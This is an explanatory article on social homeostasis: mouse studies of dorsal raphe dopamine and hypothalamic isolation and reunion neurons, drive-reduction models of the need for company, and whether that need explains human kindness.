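# Social homeostasis, loneliness and the source of human kindness

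## The claim that a need for company makes people kind

Social homeostasis is the hypothesis that the brain regulates how much company an animal has, much as it regulates how much the animal eats. Mice, rats and people all tend to seek contact after time alone, and over the past decade neuroscientists have found cells in the mouse brain whose activity rises or falls with isolation and reunion. This work bears on the old moral question of why people are kind to one another. One answer is that people are born needing company, that this need ties them to others, and that these ties lead them to treat those others decently.

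If a need for company makes people kind, kindness comes from something as ordinary as appetite. To judge that claim, we have to know what such a need consists of, and hunger is the need biologists understand best.

### Hunger as the model

The physiologist Walter Cannon coined the word homeostasis for the way a body keeps its internal conditions steady while its surroundings change. A homeostatic system keeps a quantity near a target level, the set point, by detecting and correcting departures from it. *Neural mechanisms of social homeostasis*, a 2019 review by Matthews and Tye, applies this scheme to an individual's social contact. It divides a homeostatic system into a detector that senses the present level, a control center that compares that level with the set point, and effectors that act to reduce the difference. For body temperature, the set point is about 37 degrees Celsius, and shivering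 and sweating are effectors. Often the correction also takes behaviour, and then the system needs a drive, an internal state that grows with the distance from the set point and pushes the animal to act.

For food, much of this machinery is in the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain. Fat tissue releases the hormone leptin, which Tan, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Leptin-activated hypothalamic BNC2 neurons acutely suppress food intake*, describe as the incoming signal of the feedback loop. Leptin quiets AgRP neurons, named after a protein they make, and excites POMC neurons. When an animal goes hungry, its AgRP neurons become more active and it looks for food. Activating them makes a full mouse eat, and adult mice that lose them starve within days, according to *AgRP neurons trigger long-term potentiation and facilitate food seeking*. After a meal, POMC neurons release a hormone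 that promotes fullness by acting on a receptor. AgRP neurons block that receptor and also inhibit the POMC neurons directly. Jouque, Miralpeix and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond satiety*, call the pair "yin and yang partners", but argue that POMC neurons are a mixed population with several functions.

AgRP and POMC neurons also affect eating at different speeds. Switching on AgRP neurons makes a mouse eat almost at once, while switching on POMC neurons barely changes how much it eats in the short run. Tan and colleagues found another group, the BNC2 neurons, that quickly suppresses appetite by inhibiting the AgRP neurons.

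AgRP neurons go quiet within seconds when a hungry mouse sees or smells food, often before the first bite, but they can still drive the meal because their effect on appetite outlasts their firing. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016) showed this in *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*. They used optogenetics, a method that makes chosen neurons sensitive to light so that an experimenter can switch them on or off. They stimulated the AgRP neurons of well-fed mice, stopped, and only then offered food. One minute of stimulation raised intake from 0.14 to 0.34 grams. The effect levelled off at about half an hour of stimulation, and it largely persisted when the food came half an hour after stimulation ended.

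Hunger also makes food more rewarding. In *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding*, Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues (2026) recorded dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward, while they activated AgRP neurons. The dopamine response to food grew, while the response to cocaine shrank. On their account, hunger is unpleasant in itself and also makes eating more rewarding. A need for company could likewise be unpleasant and make company more rewarding.

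If the brain regulates contact in this way, an animal's need for company should grow with time alone. On reunion it should interact more than usual (social rebound), then lose the extra interest once it has had enough (social satiety). *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis* (Liu, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reports all of this in female mice separated from their sisters for up to five days. The longer the separation, the more time the mice spent together during a ten-minute reunion, and an hour together satisfied the need built up over five days alone. The isolated mice showed no extra interest in objects and no more anxiety than mice housed in groups, which is evidence against general restlessness as the explanation. The same team found neurons that track social need and satiety, much as AgRP and POMC neurons track hunger and fullness.

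The need for company is only partly like hunger. The body stores energy as fat, which releases a hormone that the brain can detect. It has no such store of company, so a social detector has to rely on the senses and memory. Matthews and Tye suppose that this detector must identify the other animal and its rank. They also point out that finding company, unlike finding food, does not guarantee a good outcome, because the other animal may be hostile.

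### What an hour of company is worth

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned the idea of a need into arithmetic. They define the drive, D, as the distance between an animal's present state and its set point, and the reward of an outcome as the amount by which it reduces that distance. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, who train simulated agents on this principle, add a scaling constant, β:

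reward = β(D before − D after)

Suppose an animal's set point is four hours of contact a day. Let c be the hours it has had so far, and let the drive be the square of the shortfall, D = (4 − c)². The animal has had one hour, so D is 9. This is what each further hour is worth to it:

| Hours of contact | D before | D after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| from 1 to 2 | 9 | 4 | 5β |
| from 2 to 3 | 4 | 1 | 3β |
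| from 3 to 4 | 1 | 0 | 1β |
| from 4 to 5 | 0 | 1 | −1β |

An hour of the same company is worth less as the need fades, and past the set point its value is negative. The value declines because D squares the shortfall. If D were the plain shortfall, every hour up to the fourth would be worth exactly β, and a starved animal would value its first mouthful no more than its last. Keramati and Gutkin choose a curved drive partly because food rewards a hungrier animal more.

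The example is too simple in at least one respect. If c counts only the past day, it falls to zero within a day of an animal being left alone, and the animal's drive stops growing at 16. But in the mice that Liu and colleagues studied, the rebound kept growing until about the fifth day. A realistic tally would have to cover more than a day, and Matthews and Tye suggest a sliding window of days or months.

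The formula includes the animal's contact and its set point, but it has no term for whether the companion enjoyed the time or was better or worse off for it. A companion who suffers through all three hours supplies the same 9β as one who is delighted.

Khan (2025), in *[Social] Allostasis*, simulates animals that can meet their need for company through either grooming or aggression. Each agent has a variable named Socialness with a set point of 0.8. When the variable drops, the agent becomes "Lonely" and tries to touch another agent. Grooming and aggressive touches both raise Socialness by the same rule. Stressed agents sometimes attack agents of lower rank, which raises the victim's stress and reduces the attacker's loneliness. Stress also increases what an agent gains from a touch, so an agent in the state that produces attacks gets more relief from contact than a calm one with the same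 need. These equations are one modeller's choice and are not evidence about real animals, but they show that a social drive can be satisfied by contact that harms the other party. In real mice, Matthews and Tye cite a study in which adults became more aggressive after 48 hours alone, and Liu and colleagues used females because aggression and mating would have complicated the results in males.

A modeller who wants an agent to respond to its partner's state can add a term for it, as Yoshida and Man do, but that term does not follow from the need for company.

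### Being alone, being lonely, being kind

Isolation is the objective absence of company, which an experimenter can impose and time. Loneliness is the unpleasant feeling of having less company, or worse company, than one wants. People often experience one without the other. In Knowable Magazine's *Why we crave company*, the neuroscientist Kay Tye says that a person can be lonely at a party and content alone in an office. Matthews and Tye review evidence that loneliness predicts illness and low mood in people better than the number of social contacts does. Researchers can measure isolation in mice and the behaviour that follows it, but mice cannot report how they feel. It is therefore safer to say that the experiments show social need, the drive that grows when contact falls below the set point.

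Chosen solitude is isolation without loneliness, and a theory of regulated contact should account for it. An animal may choose to be alone because its set point for contact is low, as is presumably true of the orangutan, the most solitary of the great apes, or because it has had too much company. Cressy, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Mechanisms of Social Homeostasis*, treat both too much and too little contact as departures from the set point, with a tolerated range around it in which the animal does nothing. On this view, a person who takes a long walk alone after a week of visitors is correcting an error, as is one who phones a friend after too little company. The set point can also move after a long period of too little contact.

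The word "kind" in this claim can refer to several things. Affiliation means seeking and keeping friendly contact, whatever it does for the other party, as when a cat settles on a visitor's lap. Helping is behaviour that benefits another, whatever its motive, so a plumber who fixes a leak for pay is helping. Concern is a motive whose aim is the other's welfare. A parent who lies awake worrying about a child in another country feels concern but is not helping. From here on, "kindness" means helping that comes from concern.

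Under these definitions, the hunger model explains affiliation and can explain some helping, but it does not explain kindness. Explaining concern would require a further argument.

### What "innate" would have to mean

Matthews and Tye put the phrase "innate need" in quotation marks when they describe social connection. "Innate" here cannot mean unchangeable, since Cressy and colleagues hold that experience widens or narrows the range of contact an individual tolerates. An animal may also have to learn what satisfies an innate need. Hunger is as good a candidate for an inborn drive as any, yet Tan and colleagues found that the BNC2 neurons of hungry mice did not respond to the sight and smell of peanut butter until the mice had eaten some.

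The drive itself has to be inborn, meaning that too little contact distresses the animal and contact relieves that distress without the animal first having to learn that company brings other good things. The rival account is that a young mammal gets milk, warmth and safety from others, and so might learn to value company the way a dog learns to value the sound of a tin opener. Both accounts predict that an adult will seek contact after isolation.

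The best evidence would therefore come from animals reared so that companions never supplied food or heat. The genetic evidence is weaker. Liu and colleagues tested six strains of laboratory mice and found social rebound in all of them, though it was weak in two and very strong in a strain called FVB/NJ. FVB/NJ mice go blind early in life, which might have explained their strong rebound, but a version of the strain with restored sight behaved the same way. So genes affect how strongly a mouse reacts to isolation. However, all these mice had grown up with others, so the finding does not show whether the need would have formed without that upbringing.

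Evolutionary arguments fill part of the gap. Matthews and Tye list species, from honeybees and fruit flies to baboons, in which social contact is associated with longer life. In several of them the pattern holds even in laboratories with no predators. Natural selection could therefore have favoured a drive toward company, though it does not follow that each of these species evolved one. For people, an inborn need for company is a reasonable working assumption, with more support than most claims of its kind. We can accept it when assessing the argument about kindness, because the harder questions concern the argument's later steps.

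### Where the idea came from

In the late 1970s the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and colleagues found that small doses of morphine made puppies, young guinea pigs and chicks cry less when separated from their companions. Drugs that block opioids tended to have the opposite effect. Panksepp inferred that the brain's own opioids produce the comfort of contact, so that separation is a little like opioid withdrawal. But Matthews and Tye report a later finding that a drug acting on one type of opioid receptor made isolated young rats play more. If opioids simply substituted for company, the drug should have reduced the rats' interest in others. Opioids therefore seem to be involved both in wanting company and in having had enough of it.

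In their 1995 review *The Need to Belong*, the psychologists Roy Baumeister and Mark Leary argued that people need frequent, pleasant contact with a few others, within lasting relationships in which each person cares about the other's welfare. They expected this need to behave like an appetite: people with enough close ties should be less eager to form new ones, and a new tie should be able to replace a lost one. Their account comes closer to explaining kindness than the mouse experiments do, because mutual care is part of what satisfies the need. But the need still concerns one's own welfare, and someone could badly want to be cared for while giving little care in return.

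John Cacioppo, also a psychologist, proposed that loneliness is an alarm, an unpleasant signal that evolved because isolated individuals were in danger. Like pain, it prompts them to act. In Matthews and Tye's summary of this line of work, the signal motivates people to reconnect, but it also puts them into a short-term mode of self-preservation in which they watch for threats. This second effect fits poorly with the idea that loneliness makes people good to each other. Ding Liu, the first author of the 2025 mouse study, also tied the alarm to the lonely individual's own health, telling Harvard MCB that loneliness is "an alarm signal that you need some social activities for your health".

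Biologists had long used "social homeostasis" for the stable organisation of ant and termite colonies. In 2019, Matthews and Tye applied the term to individual animals and modelled it with the detector, control center and effectors described above. *Neural Circuits of Social and Physiological Needs* (2025), a review in a standard neuroscience annual, lists social interaction with food, water and sleep as a need that homeostasis regulates.

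### From needing company to being kind

One argument about kindness draws on this research, although none of the research was designed to explain kindness. The argument is that people are born with a need for company, that this need is what anchors their kindness, and that a mind without the need, perhaps an artificial one, would therefore lack that anchor.

The biology supports the first step but provides no evidence for or against the others. The conclusion also needs a stronger middle step than it first appears to, because it follows only if nothing but the need for company can anchor kindness. If that need is one source of kindness among several, a mind without it could still be kind for some other reason. How plausible the stronger step is depends on what "anchor" means, and there are three competing readings.

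The instrumental link is the hypothesis that people help in order to get or keep company. It fits the drive formula well, because an animal that learns from reward can learn to act ahead of a need. Keramati and Gutkin discuss animals that received ethanol, which lowers body temperature, always after the same cue. Over eight days the drop in temperature faded, and when the cue came without ethanol, the animals' temperature rose above normal. They had learned to correct for the drop before it happened. A social animal could similarly learn that a companion it neglects will leave, and so treat the companion well before it becomes lonely. *Companion animals support human wellbeing and health*, a review of relations between people and their pets, leans towards this view when it says that socialising "before all" benefits the one who seeks the contact. But this kind of helping involves no concern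 for the other party. It should stop when the helper has enough company, or when the other party has no way of leaving. People can also relieve the need with less effort, in ways that do nothing for anyone else. *Opioid Regulation of Social Homeostasis* describes people easing loneliness by thinking of someone they are attached to, or through "other sources of relief", which in a review about addiction includes drugs.

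If the link is developmental, the need for company acts before concern exists, by keeping parents with children and friends with friends long enough for concern to form. After that, concern no longer depends on how much company someone currently wants. A mother who has had far too much of her children's company by evening still gets up when one of them is ill. This reading allows for real kindness, and it predicts that a lack of company early in life would damage kindness more than a lonely week in adulthood. It also weakens the last step of the argument, because a mind without the need would miss the usual route to concern but might still develop it if something else kept it among others for long enough.

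Under the hypothesis of separate drives, concern for others does not depend on social need. The two rest on different mechanisms, and they occur together in most people because both are useful to an animal that lives in groups. If so, it should be possible to find individuals who crave company but care little about anyone, and others who care a great deal but are happy alone. Changing one drive should leave the other largely unchanged. We would then be unable to infer whether a mind is kind from its lack of social need.

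More than one of the readings can be partly true. A child may share toys to keep a playmate and later come to care about the playmate, in which case the instrumental link has turned into the developmental one. The readings differ most over an individual whose need for company is already satisfied, or who can have company without helping. If helping then disappears, that supports the instrumental link. If it persists, the other two readings remain possible, and only the individual's history, or a case where need or concern is present without the other, can decide between them.

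## Dopamine neurons in the midbrains of isolated mice

Most neurons in the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small region near the back of the brain, make serotonin, but a sparse group makes dopamine. Gillian Matthews, then a doctoral student at Imperial College London, planned to study how drugs of abuse affect these dopamine neurons. Each mouse spent 24 hours alone during the experiment. MIT News' *Pinpointing loneliness in the brain* reports that Matthews noticed stronger connections in the region even in the control mice, which had received no drugs, so the day alone seemed to be responsible.

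In *Dorsal Raphe Dopamine Neurons Represent the Experience of Social Isolation*, Matthews, Nieh and colleagues (2016) measured the strength of the synapses through which other neurons excite the dopamine cells. These synapses pass current through two kinds of receptor, AMPA and NMDA, and a higher ratio of AMPA to NMDA current indicates a stronger connection. In brain slices from male mice, the ratio was higher after 24 hours of isolation. Of the two mouse lines tested, the one with more recordings had 25 from isolated mice and 25 from grouped ones. Its test statistics imply a large difference, about 1.2 standard deviations.

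A change of surroundings did not explain the strengthening. Mice moved to a new cage with their cagemates showed no detectable strengthening, while mice moved alone did, although there were only nine recordings from the first group and six from the second. Among isolated mice, the number of former cagemates accounted for 53 percent of the variation in synaptic strength across 15 recordings. This result fits the homeostatic account, because a mouse taken from a larger group would be further below its set point if that set point depends on the company it is used to.

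The team ran the same test on dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area (VTA), a midbrain region that other researchers had linked to social reward, and found no significant difference. But with only 12 recordings from isolated mice and 8 from grouped mice, the team could easily have missed a moderate effect.

To measure the activity of the dorsal raphe neurons in live animals, the researchers gave nine mice a protein that glows more brightly when neurons are active, and recorded the glow through an optic fibre. They then put an unfamiliar juvenile mouse into each adult's home cage. At first contact, activity rose significantly more if the adult had just spent 24 hours alone than if it had been living with others. In isolated mice, activity also rose more in response to the juvenile than to an unfamiliar object.

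Unlike AgRP neurons, which become less active when food appears, these dopamine neurons became more active when another mouse appeared. The recordings therefore don't show that they detect isolation while it lasts. Hypothalamic neurons connected to this region are better candidates for that. Isolation may instead prime the dopamine neurons to respond strongly when another mouse arrives.

### Mice seek company but avoid the stimulation

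Matthews and colleagues next used optogenetics to activate the neurons in mice that lived in groups, which had no obvious shortage of company. Each mouse could move between a compartment with a juvenile under a wire cup and a compartment with no juvenile. During stimulation, the 11 mice with light-sensitive neurons spent relatively more time on the juvenile's side. The average change was about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the individual changes. Light had no such effect on 11 control mice. The experiment gave the same result in a second mouse line.

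Stimulation could have this effect because it is pleasant, or because it is unpleasant in a way that prompts the animal to look for company. If it is pleasant, mice should work to get more of it. When five mice with light-sensitive neurons could turn on the light by poking their noses into a port, they poked that port no more than an inactive one. In a chamber where the light came on in only one half, 28 such mice spent less time in that half.

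Animals might leave the lit half simply because the light agitates them, so the team also tested mice after the stimulation had ended. Compared with six controls, six mice still avoided the area where they had been stimulated. They seemed to have learned that something bad happened there.

The combination of approach and avoidance led Matthews and colleagues to describe a "loneliness-like state". Stimulating dopamine neurons in the VTA also makes mice more sociable, but mice will work for that stimulation and come to prefer places where they received it. VTA stimulation therefore seems to make company attractive as a reward, whereas a mouse whose dorsal raphe dopamine neurons are stimulated seems to seek company to escape a bad state, as a hungry animal eats to relieve its hunger.

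This is a good argument against pleasure as the explanation, but it doesn't show that company brings relief. Matthews and colleagues tested avoidance only without a companion. A test of relief would put a companion in the lit half of the chamber and see whether the mice stopped avoiding it. The avoidance also does not fit easily with their recordings. The neurons are naturally most active at first contact, so if their activity were always unpleasant, meeting another mouse after a day alone should be unpleasant too. Perhaps the activity is aversive only when no company is available, or perhaps repeated pulses of light produce a state that natural activity does not.

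Inhibiting the neurons gave evidence that they contribute to social rebound, the increase in sociability after isolation. Inhibition made no detectable difference to the social preference of 13 group-housed mice. After 24 hours of isolation, social preference was about 1.1 standard deviations weaker in 11 mice with inhibited neurons than in seven controls. But the controls showed only a trend toward greater sociability after isolation, so the experiment is stronger evidence that inhibition lowers sociability in isolated mice than that it prevents a rebound.

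### Dominant mice respond more

Mice that live together form a dominance hierarchy, and the effects of manipulating these neurons depended on a mouse's place in it. Stimulation increased both sociability and avoidance of the lit area more in dominant mice, and inhibition after isolation reduced sociability more in dominant mice. In these small samples, rank accounted for 49 percent of the variation in the effect of stimulation on sociability (11 mice), 27 percent for avoidance (17 mice) and 62 percent for inhibition (11 mice).

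Matthews and colleagues infer that the neurons represent something about the experience of isolation, beyond the absence of the sight and smell of other animals. A dominant mouse may lose more when it loses its group. Kay Tye, a senior author, told MIT News that a subordinate mouse that gets beaten up every day may feel "socially excluded already". That would fit the distinction between isolation and loneliness, though rank only roughly indicates how a mouse feels about its companions. The correlations also don't show whether rank changes the neurons or differences in the neurons affect rank.

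### Three projections, three effects

To investigate how the same neurons could produce both approach and avoidance, Lee, Matthews and colleagues (2025) separately stimulated three of their projections to other parts of the brain in *Separable dorsal raphe dopamine projections mimic the facets of a loneliness-like state*. One goes to the central amygdala, which helps organise responses to threats. Another goes to the posterior basolateral amygdala, part of a complex involved in learning about both good and bad outcomes. The third goes to the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis (BNST), a neighbouring structure associated with longer-lasting responses to uncertain threats.

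All the mice were male and lived in groups during the stimulation experiments. The table gives the number of mice with light-sensitive neurons in each test.

| Projection stimulated | Preference for another mouse's company | Time in the place with stimulation | Rearing near a juvenile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central amygdala | Increased (29 mice) | No significant change (28) | No significant change (22) |
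| Posterior basolateral amygdala | No significant change (14) | Decreased (14) | No significant change |
| BNST | No significant change (27) | No significant change (29) | Increased (24) |

Mice rear, or stand on their hind legs, when they explore. Lee and colleagues connect rearing with the watchfulness that often accompanies loneliness in people. That interpretation is generous, since stimulating the BNST projection did not significantly change behaviour in a standard maze test of anxiety and exploration.

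The evidence for the projection to the central amygdala was stronger because inhibiting it supported the same conclusion. After 24 hours alone, 20 mice with this projection inhibited showed less social preference than 12 controls. Inhibiting either of the other projections had no significant effect, but those tests used only six or seven mice with inhibited fibres.

These findings complicate the 2016 argument that the mice sought company because they felt bad, which rested on one kind of stimulation producing both approach and avoidance. Lee and colleagues describe a sequence in which the unpleasant state leads to the motivation to correct it, but stimulating the central amygdala projection increased sociability without producing measurable avoidance. The neurons may instead send out parallel signals, one that makes the animal feel bad and another that moves it toward company. In an isolated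 mouse, both signals would normally occur together, even if the feeling did not cause the approach.

The mice did not work for stimulation of any of the three projections, and they showed no significant preference for the places where they received it, so there is still no reason to think they were pursuing a pleasure. The central amygdala result suggests a push toward company that need not feel either good or bad.

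### What the reviewers questioned

In comments that the journal eLife published alongside the paper, one reviewer objected that the central amygdala group was much larger than the others. In reply, Lee and colleagues drew 14 mice at random from the 29 in that group, to match the number in the posterior basolateral amygdala group, and repeated the draw a thousand times. The increase in sociability was statistically significant in only 40.5 percent of the draws.

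They took this as a sign of a moderate effect that varies between mice. It also means a test on 14 mice would miss an effect of this size more often than not. So the posterior basolateral amygdala may also influence sociability, and the regions' roles could overlap more than the table suggests. The BNST result is more secure, because the same procedure found a significant effect in only 1.1 percent of draws from that group.

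Another concern was that light aimed at one projection might also activate others. In the tracing experiment, 55 percent of the dopamine neurons that reached the central amygdala also reached the BNST, and stimulating the end of one branch can send a signal back to the cell body and out along another branch. Lee and colleagues answered that the two projections had different effects on behaviour, which would be hard to explain if each stimulation had activated both equally. They acknowledged that the light might also have excited fibres that were only passing through the area.

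A reviewer also pointed out that most of the experiments had no isolated animals, a serious gap in a paper about loneliness. The researchers replied that they had wanted to see whether stimulation could reproduce parts of the state in mice that were not isolated. They changed the verb in the title, so that the projections "mimic" a loneliness-like state rather than "mediate" it.

Lee and colleagues compared the two conditions by recording neurons in the central amygdala of group-housed mice during stimulation, and again after a day of isolation without it. Isolation did not shift the neurons' responses toward those seen during stimulation. They deliberately used light too weak to change behaviour much, so the comparison was not an ideal test, but the result leaves some doubt about how closely the artificial state resembles the natural one.

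The experiments also do not establish that dopamine produces these effects. The neurons release glutamate as well, which acts faster, and a reviewer noted that the team had not blocked dopamine receptors to separate the two. The term "dopamine neurons" therefore only identifies the cells here, since it is uncertain which chemical produces each effect.

Dominant mice again showed a larger increase in sociability when the researchers stimulated the central amygdala projection, but rank now accounted for about 30 percent of the variation, in a sample of 29. Rank did not significantly predict how strongly mice avoided stimulation of the posterior basolateral amygdala projection. Small samples may have inflated some of the larger correlations in 2016.

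### Loneliness or general alertness

Sleep researchers have a different view of the same cells. Cho, Treweek and colleagues (2017) argue in *Dorsal Raphe Dopamine Neurons Modulate Arousal and Promote Wakefulness by Salient Stimuli* that the neurons help wake an animal and keep it alert. According to the group's summary in *Proceedings of the Sixth Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank*, the neurons responded to arousing events, both pleasant and unpleasant, and were most active when mice were awake. Stimulating them woke sleeping mice, and inhibiting them made mice less likely to wake when a tone played.

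On this reading, the neurons signal salience, meaning how much an event matters to the animal at that moment. Another mouse matters more after a day alone, so the neurons respond more to one. *Dorsal Raphe Dopamine Neurons Signal Motivational Salience Dependent on Internal State* supports this view with recordings from mice learning to associate cues with rewards and punishments. The neurons came to respond to both kinds of cue. They responded less to reward cues once the animals were sated, and more to unexpected outcomes than to expected ones.

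Some of the evidence from 2016 counts against the idea that these neurons send a general alerting signal. Isolated mice responded more to a juvenile than to a new object. Stimulation did not make mice run around more or spend more time near a new object, although the novelty tests used only five mice from one line and nine from another. Inhibition changed social preference only after isolation. Arousal alone also does not explain why mice avoid stimulation of the dorsal raphe neurons. *Brainwide dopamine dynamics across sleep-wake transitions*, by Chen, Tu and Lu, reported that activating dopamine neurons in either the dorsal raphe or the VTA promotes wakefulness. Yet mice seek out stimulation of the VTA.

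A more specific version of the salience account withstands most of these objections. The same neurons could respond to many important things, with the animal's current need determining which produces the strongest response. Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern for food and water in *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*. Overlapping groups of midbrain dopamine neurons responded to cues for both, but activating hunger neurons amplified only the responses to food cues. Social need could affect the dorsal raphe in a similar way.

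A new object is a weak test of whether isolation increases general arousal, because a mouse doesn't need one. A better test would offer both food and company to hungry mice that have not been isolated and to well-fed mice that have. If isolation increased only the dorsal raphe response to company, social need would have a specific effect on these cells. If it also increased the response to food, general arousal would be a more plausible explanation.

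The evidence so far suggests that dorsal raphe dopamine neurons have a broader function than loneliness but contribute to the behaviour of isolated mice. Other dopamine neurons contribute too. *Oxytocin signaling in the ventral tegmental area mediates social isolation-induced craving* reports that destroying dopamine fibres in the prefrontal cortex, a target of the ventral tegmental area (VTA), prevented the extra social interaction that adolescent mice show after a week alone. Assigning reward to the VTA and relief to the dorsal raphe is therefore too simple. *The Dopaminergic Cells in the Median Raphe Region Regulate Social Behavior* reports that stimulating dopamine neurons in the neighbouring median raphe reduced social interest.

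### What "prosocial" means in these experiments

Lee and colleagues write that stimulating the dorsal raphe neurons induces a "prosocial state", and they attribute "pro-social effects" to the central amygdala projection. In research on helping, "prosocial" usually describes behaviour that benefits someone else. Lee and colleagues use it to describe a mouse spending more time near another mouse or sniffing its face for longer. Face sniffing increased by about four seconds in a three-minute meeting.

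Neither Matthews and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues measured helping. In the main test, the juvenile sat under a wire cup, and the adult could not improve the juvenile's situation. The researchers did not record whether the juvenile benefited from the visit. They measured affiliation at most, and perhaps not even that, since Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an adult male might attend to another mouse to defend its territory.

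## Hypothalamic neurons that register isolation and reunion

The dorsal raphe dopamine neurons respond most when another mouse arrives, so other cells must register that a mouse is alone. Earlier work had mostly studied what makes company rewarding. Ding Liu, Catherine Dulac and their colleagues at Harvard University looked for cells that register isolation in the hypothalamus, which also contains the neurons for hunger and thirst. In Harvard's *Food, water — and a friendly face*, Liu says that to find hunger neurons, one should look for cells that are active while an animal goes without food, rather than while it eats. The team likewise looked for cells that are active while a mouse is without company.

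### A rebound that levels off

Liu and colleagues kept sister mice in groups of at least three, then separated one from the rest. On the first, third and fifth days, she met a former cagemate for ten minutes in a fresh cage, so her "five days alone" included two short visits. The researchers totaled the time she spent approaching, sniffing, grooming, crawling under or touching heads with the other mouse. They usually counted only interactions she started, so the total mainly reflects her own interest in company.

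The rebound began to build during the first 12 hours of isolation, and it was no larger after seven or ten days than after five. It faded gradually within the first hour of reunion.

Isolation also changed which company the mice preferred. When they could choose between a chamber with one cagemate and a chamber with three, isolated mice preferred the three, while group-housed mice did not. Isolated mice were also less drawn to strangers. This supports Liu and colleagues' view that isolation drives a mouse back towards its own group, since boredom alone should have made strangers more interesting.

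The two strains with weak rebounds were BALB/c and DBA. C57BL/6J (C57), a standard laboratory mouse, had a moderate one. The best evidence about the circuit comes from FVB mice, the strain that isolation affects most, because the team used them for most of the work on the brain and repeated some of it in C57 mice.

### Two groups of cells in the preoptic nucleus

The medial preoptic nucleus is a small cluster of cells near the front of the hypothalamus that contributes to several kinds of social behaviour, including mating. To watch single cells there, Liu and colleagues implanted a lens 0.6 millimetres wide in each of six FVB mice and six C57 mice and filmed neurons that glowed when active. In each session a mouse spent several minutes alone, several with a cagemate, and then several alone again.

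Some cells were active while the mouse was alone, went quiet soon after the cagemate came in, and became active again when the cagemate left. Liu and colleagues call these isolation neurons. Other cells, which they call reunion neurons, were silent while the mouse was alone and active when she had company.

The isolation neurons changed as the need for company grew. This is better evidence that they are involved in that need than their being quieter in company, which could have other causes. In both strains, mice with more active isolation neurons had larger rebounds. In FVB mice, but not in C57 mice, the number of isolation neurons also rose with the rebound and then levelled off. The reunion neurons showed no such relationship. After three days alone, the two strains had similar numbers of isolation neurons, but these cells were more active in FVB mice, which may partly explain why isolation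 affects them more.

The cells were also fairly selective. In four FVB mice, the cells' response to a reunion was clearly different from their response to food, a pup, a castrated male, a female stranger or being held up by the tail.

To control the cells, the team first had to tag them. They used mice engineered so that any neuron active around the time of a drug injection permanently switches on a chosen gene. An injection during isolation tagged isolation neurons, and one during a reunion tagged reunion neurons. The isolation neurons excite the cells they connect to, while about 80 percent of the reunion neurons inhibit theirs. The team then traced the wiring with a modified rabies virus that travels backwards across a single synapse, and found that reunion neurons connect directly to isolation neurons.

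Liu and colleagues conclude that company activates the reunion neurons, which then silence the isolation neurons. When company ends, the inhibition stops and the isolation neurons become active again. This is a reasonable inference from the wiring, but the team did not test it directly by switching on the reunion neurons while recording from the isolation neurons.

### Switching the cells on and off

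The team used optogenetics to change the activity of each group. The table shows the effects on social behaviour in FVB mice.

| Change to the neurons | Condition of the mouse | Effect on social interaction | Mice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation neurons on | Living in a group | Increased | 10 |
| Isolation neurons off | After isolation | Smaller rebound | 8 |
| Reunion neurons on | Living in a group | No significant change | 7 |
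| Reunion neurons on | After isolation | Smaller rebound | 6 |
| Reunion neurons off | After isolation | No increase in rebound | 8 |

Mice avoided a chamber where light activated their isolation neurons and preferred one where it activated their reunion neurons. Needing company therefore seems unpleasant, and the signal that company has arrived seems pleasant.

Isolation neurons go quiet soon after a reunion begins, but a mouse can take up to an hour to satisfy its need for company, so the neurons' effect may outlast their firing. To test this, Liu and colleagues used light to stimulate the isolation neurons of group-housed mice for 5, 10 or 20 minutes, and brought in a companion only after turning the light off. The mice still interacted more than usual, and longer stimulation had a larger effect. Similarly, stimulating hunger neurons before food is available makes a mouse eat more later.

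The results for the reunion neurons are less complete. If these cells end the rebound, silencing them should prolong or strengthen it, but silencing them in eight mice did neither. Liu and colleagues suggest that they may have tagged too few of the cells, or that the brain has other ways of registering that the mouse has had enough company. Activating reunion neurons can reduce a rebound, but it is unclear whether a normal rebound needs them to end.

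### Where the isolation signal goes

Isolation neurons send fibres to many parts of the brain, and the team stimulated two of these pathways separately, each in six mice. One leads to the lateral habenula, a region that processes unpleasant events. Stimulating this pathway made mice avoid the place where they were stimulated, but it did not change how much they ate or how sociable they were. The other leads to the arcuate nucleus, which contains the AgRP and POMC neurons. Stimulating that pathway made hungry mice eat less, but it did not cause avoidance or affect social behaviour. Isolation also activated the appetite-suppressing POMC neurons, and isolated mice lost weight, so isolation may reduce appetite.

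The bad feeling of being alone does not seem to be enough to send a mouse looking for company, though it may still help the mouse learn to avoid being alone. Stimulating the whole group of isolation neurons produced both avoidance and social interest, but stimulating the habenula pathway produced only avoidance. In the dorsal raphe experiments, stimulating the pathway to the central amygdala had increased sociability without any measurable avoidance.

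Oxytocin, a hormone popularly linked with the pleasure of being close to someone, may help build up the need for company while mice are alone. Isolation activated oxytocin neurons in another part of the hypothalamus. The team controlled these cells with chemogenetics, a method that makes chosen neurons respond to a drug. Activating the neurons during isolation led to a larger social rebound after reunion, and inhibiting them led to a smaller one. Blocking oxytocin receptors with a drug during isolation also reduced the rebound. The researchers gave the last doses several hours before the reunion so that the drugs would affect only the time alone.

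The reunion neurons and the isolation neurons have several connections in common. The reunion neurons send especially dense fibres to the VTA, whose dopamine neurons contribute to social reward. When three FVB mice were reunited with a cagemate, dopamine rose in the nucleus accumbens, one of the VTA's main targets. A drug that keeps dopamine active for longer increased the rebound in six mice. The reunion neurons may therefore have two opposing effects, reducing the need for company while helping to make company rewarding, just as a first bite of food can reduce hunger while helping to make eating rewarding.

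Reunion neurons also send fibres to the dorsal raphe, so they might contribute to the burst of dopamine activity that Matthews and her colleagues recorded there when an isolated mouse met another. Liu and colleagues found the connection but did not test what it does.

### How a mouse can tell that it has company

The brain must detect contact to regulate it, so Liu and colleagues tested several senses in turn. They ruled out sight as the main one because blind and sighted FVB mice had similar rebounds.

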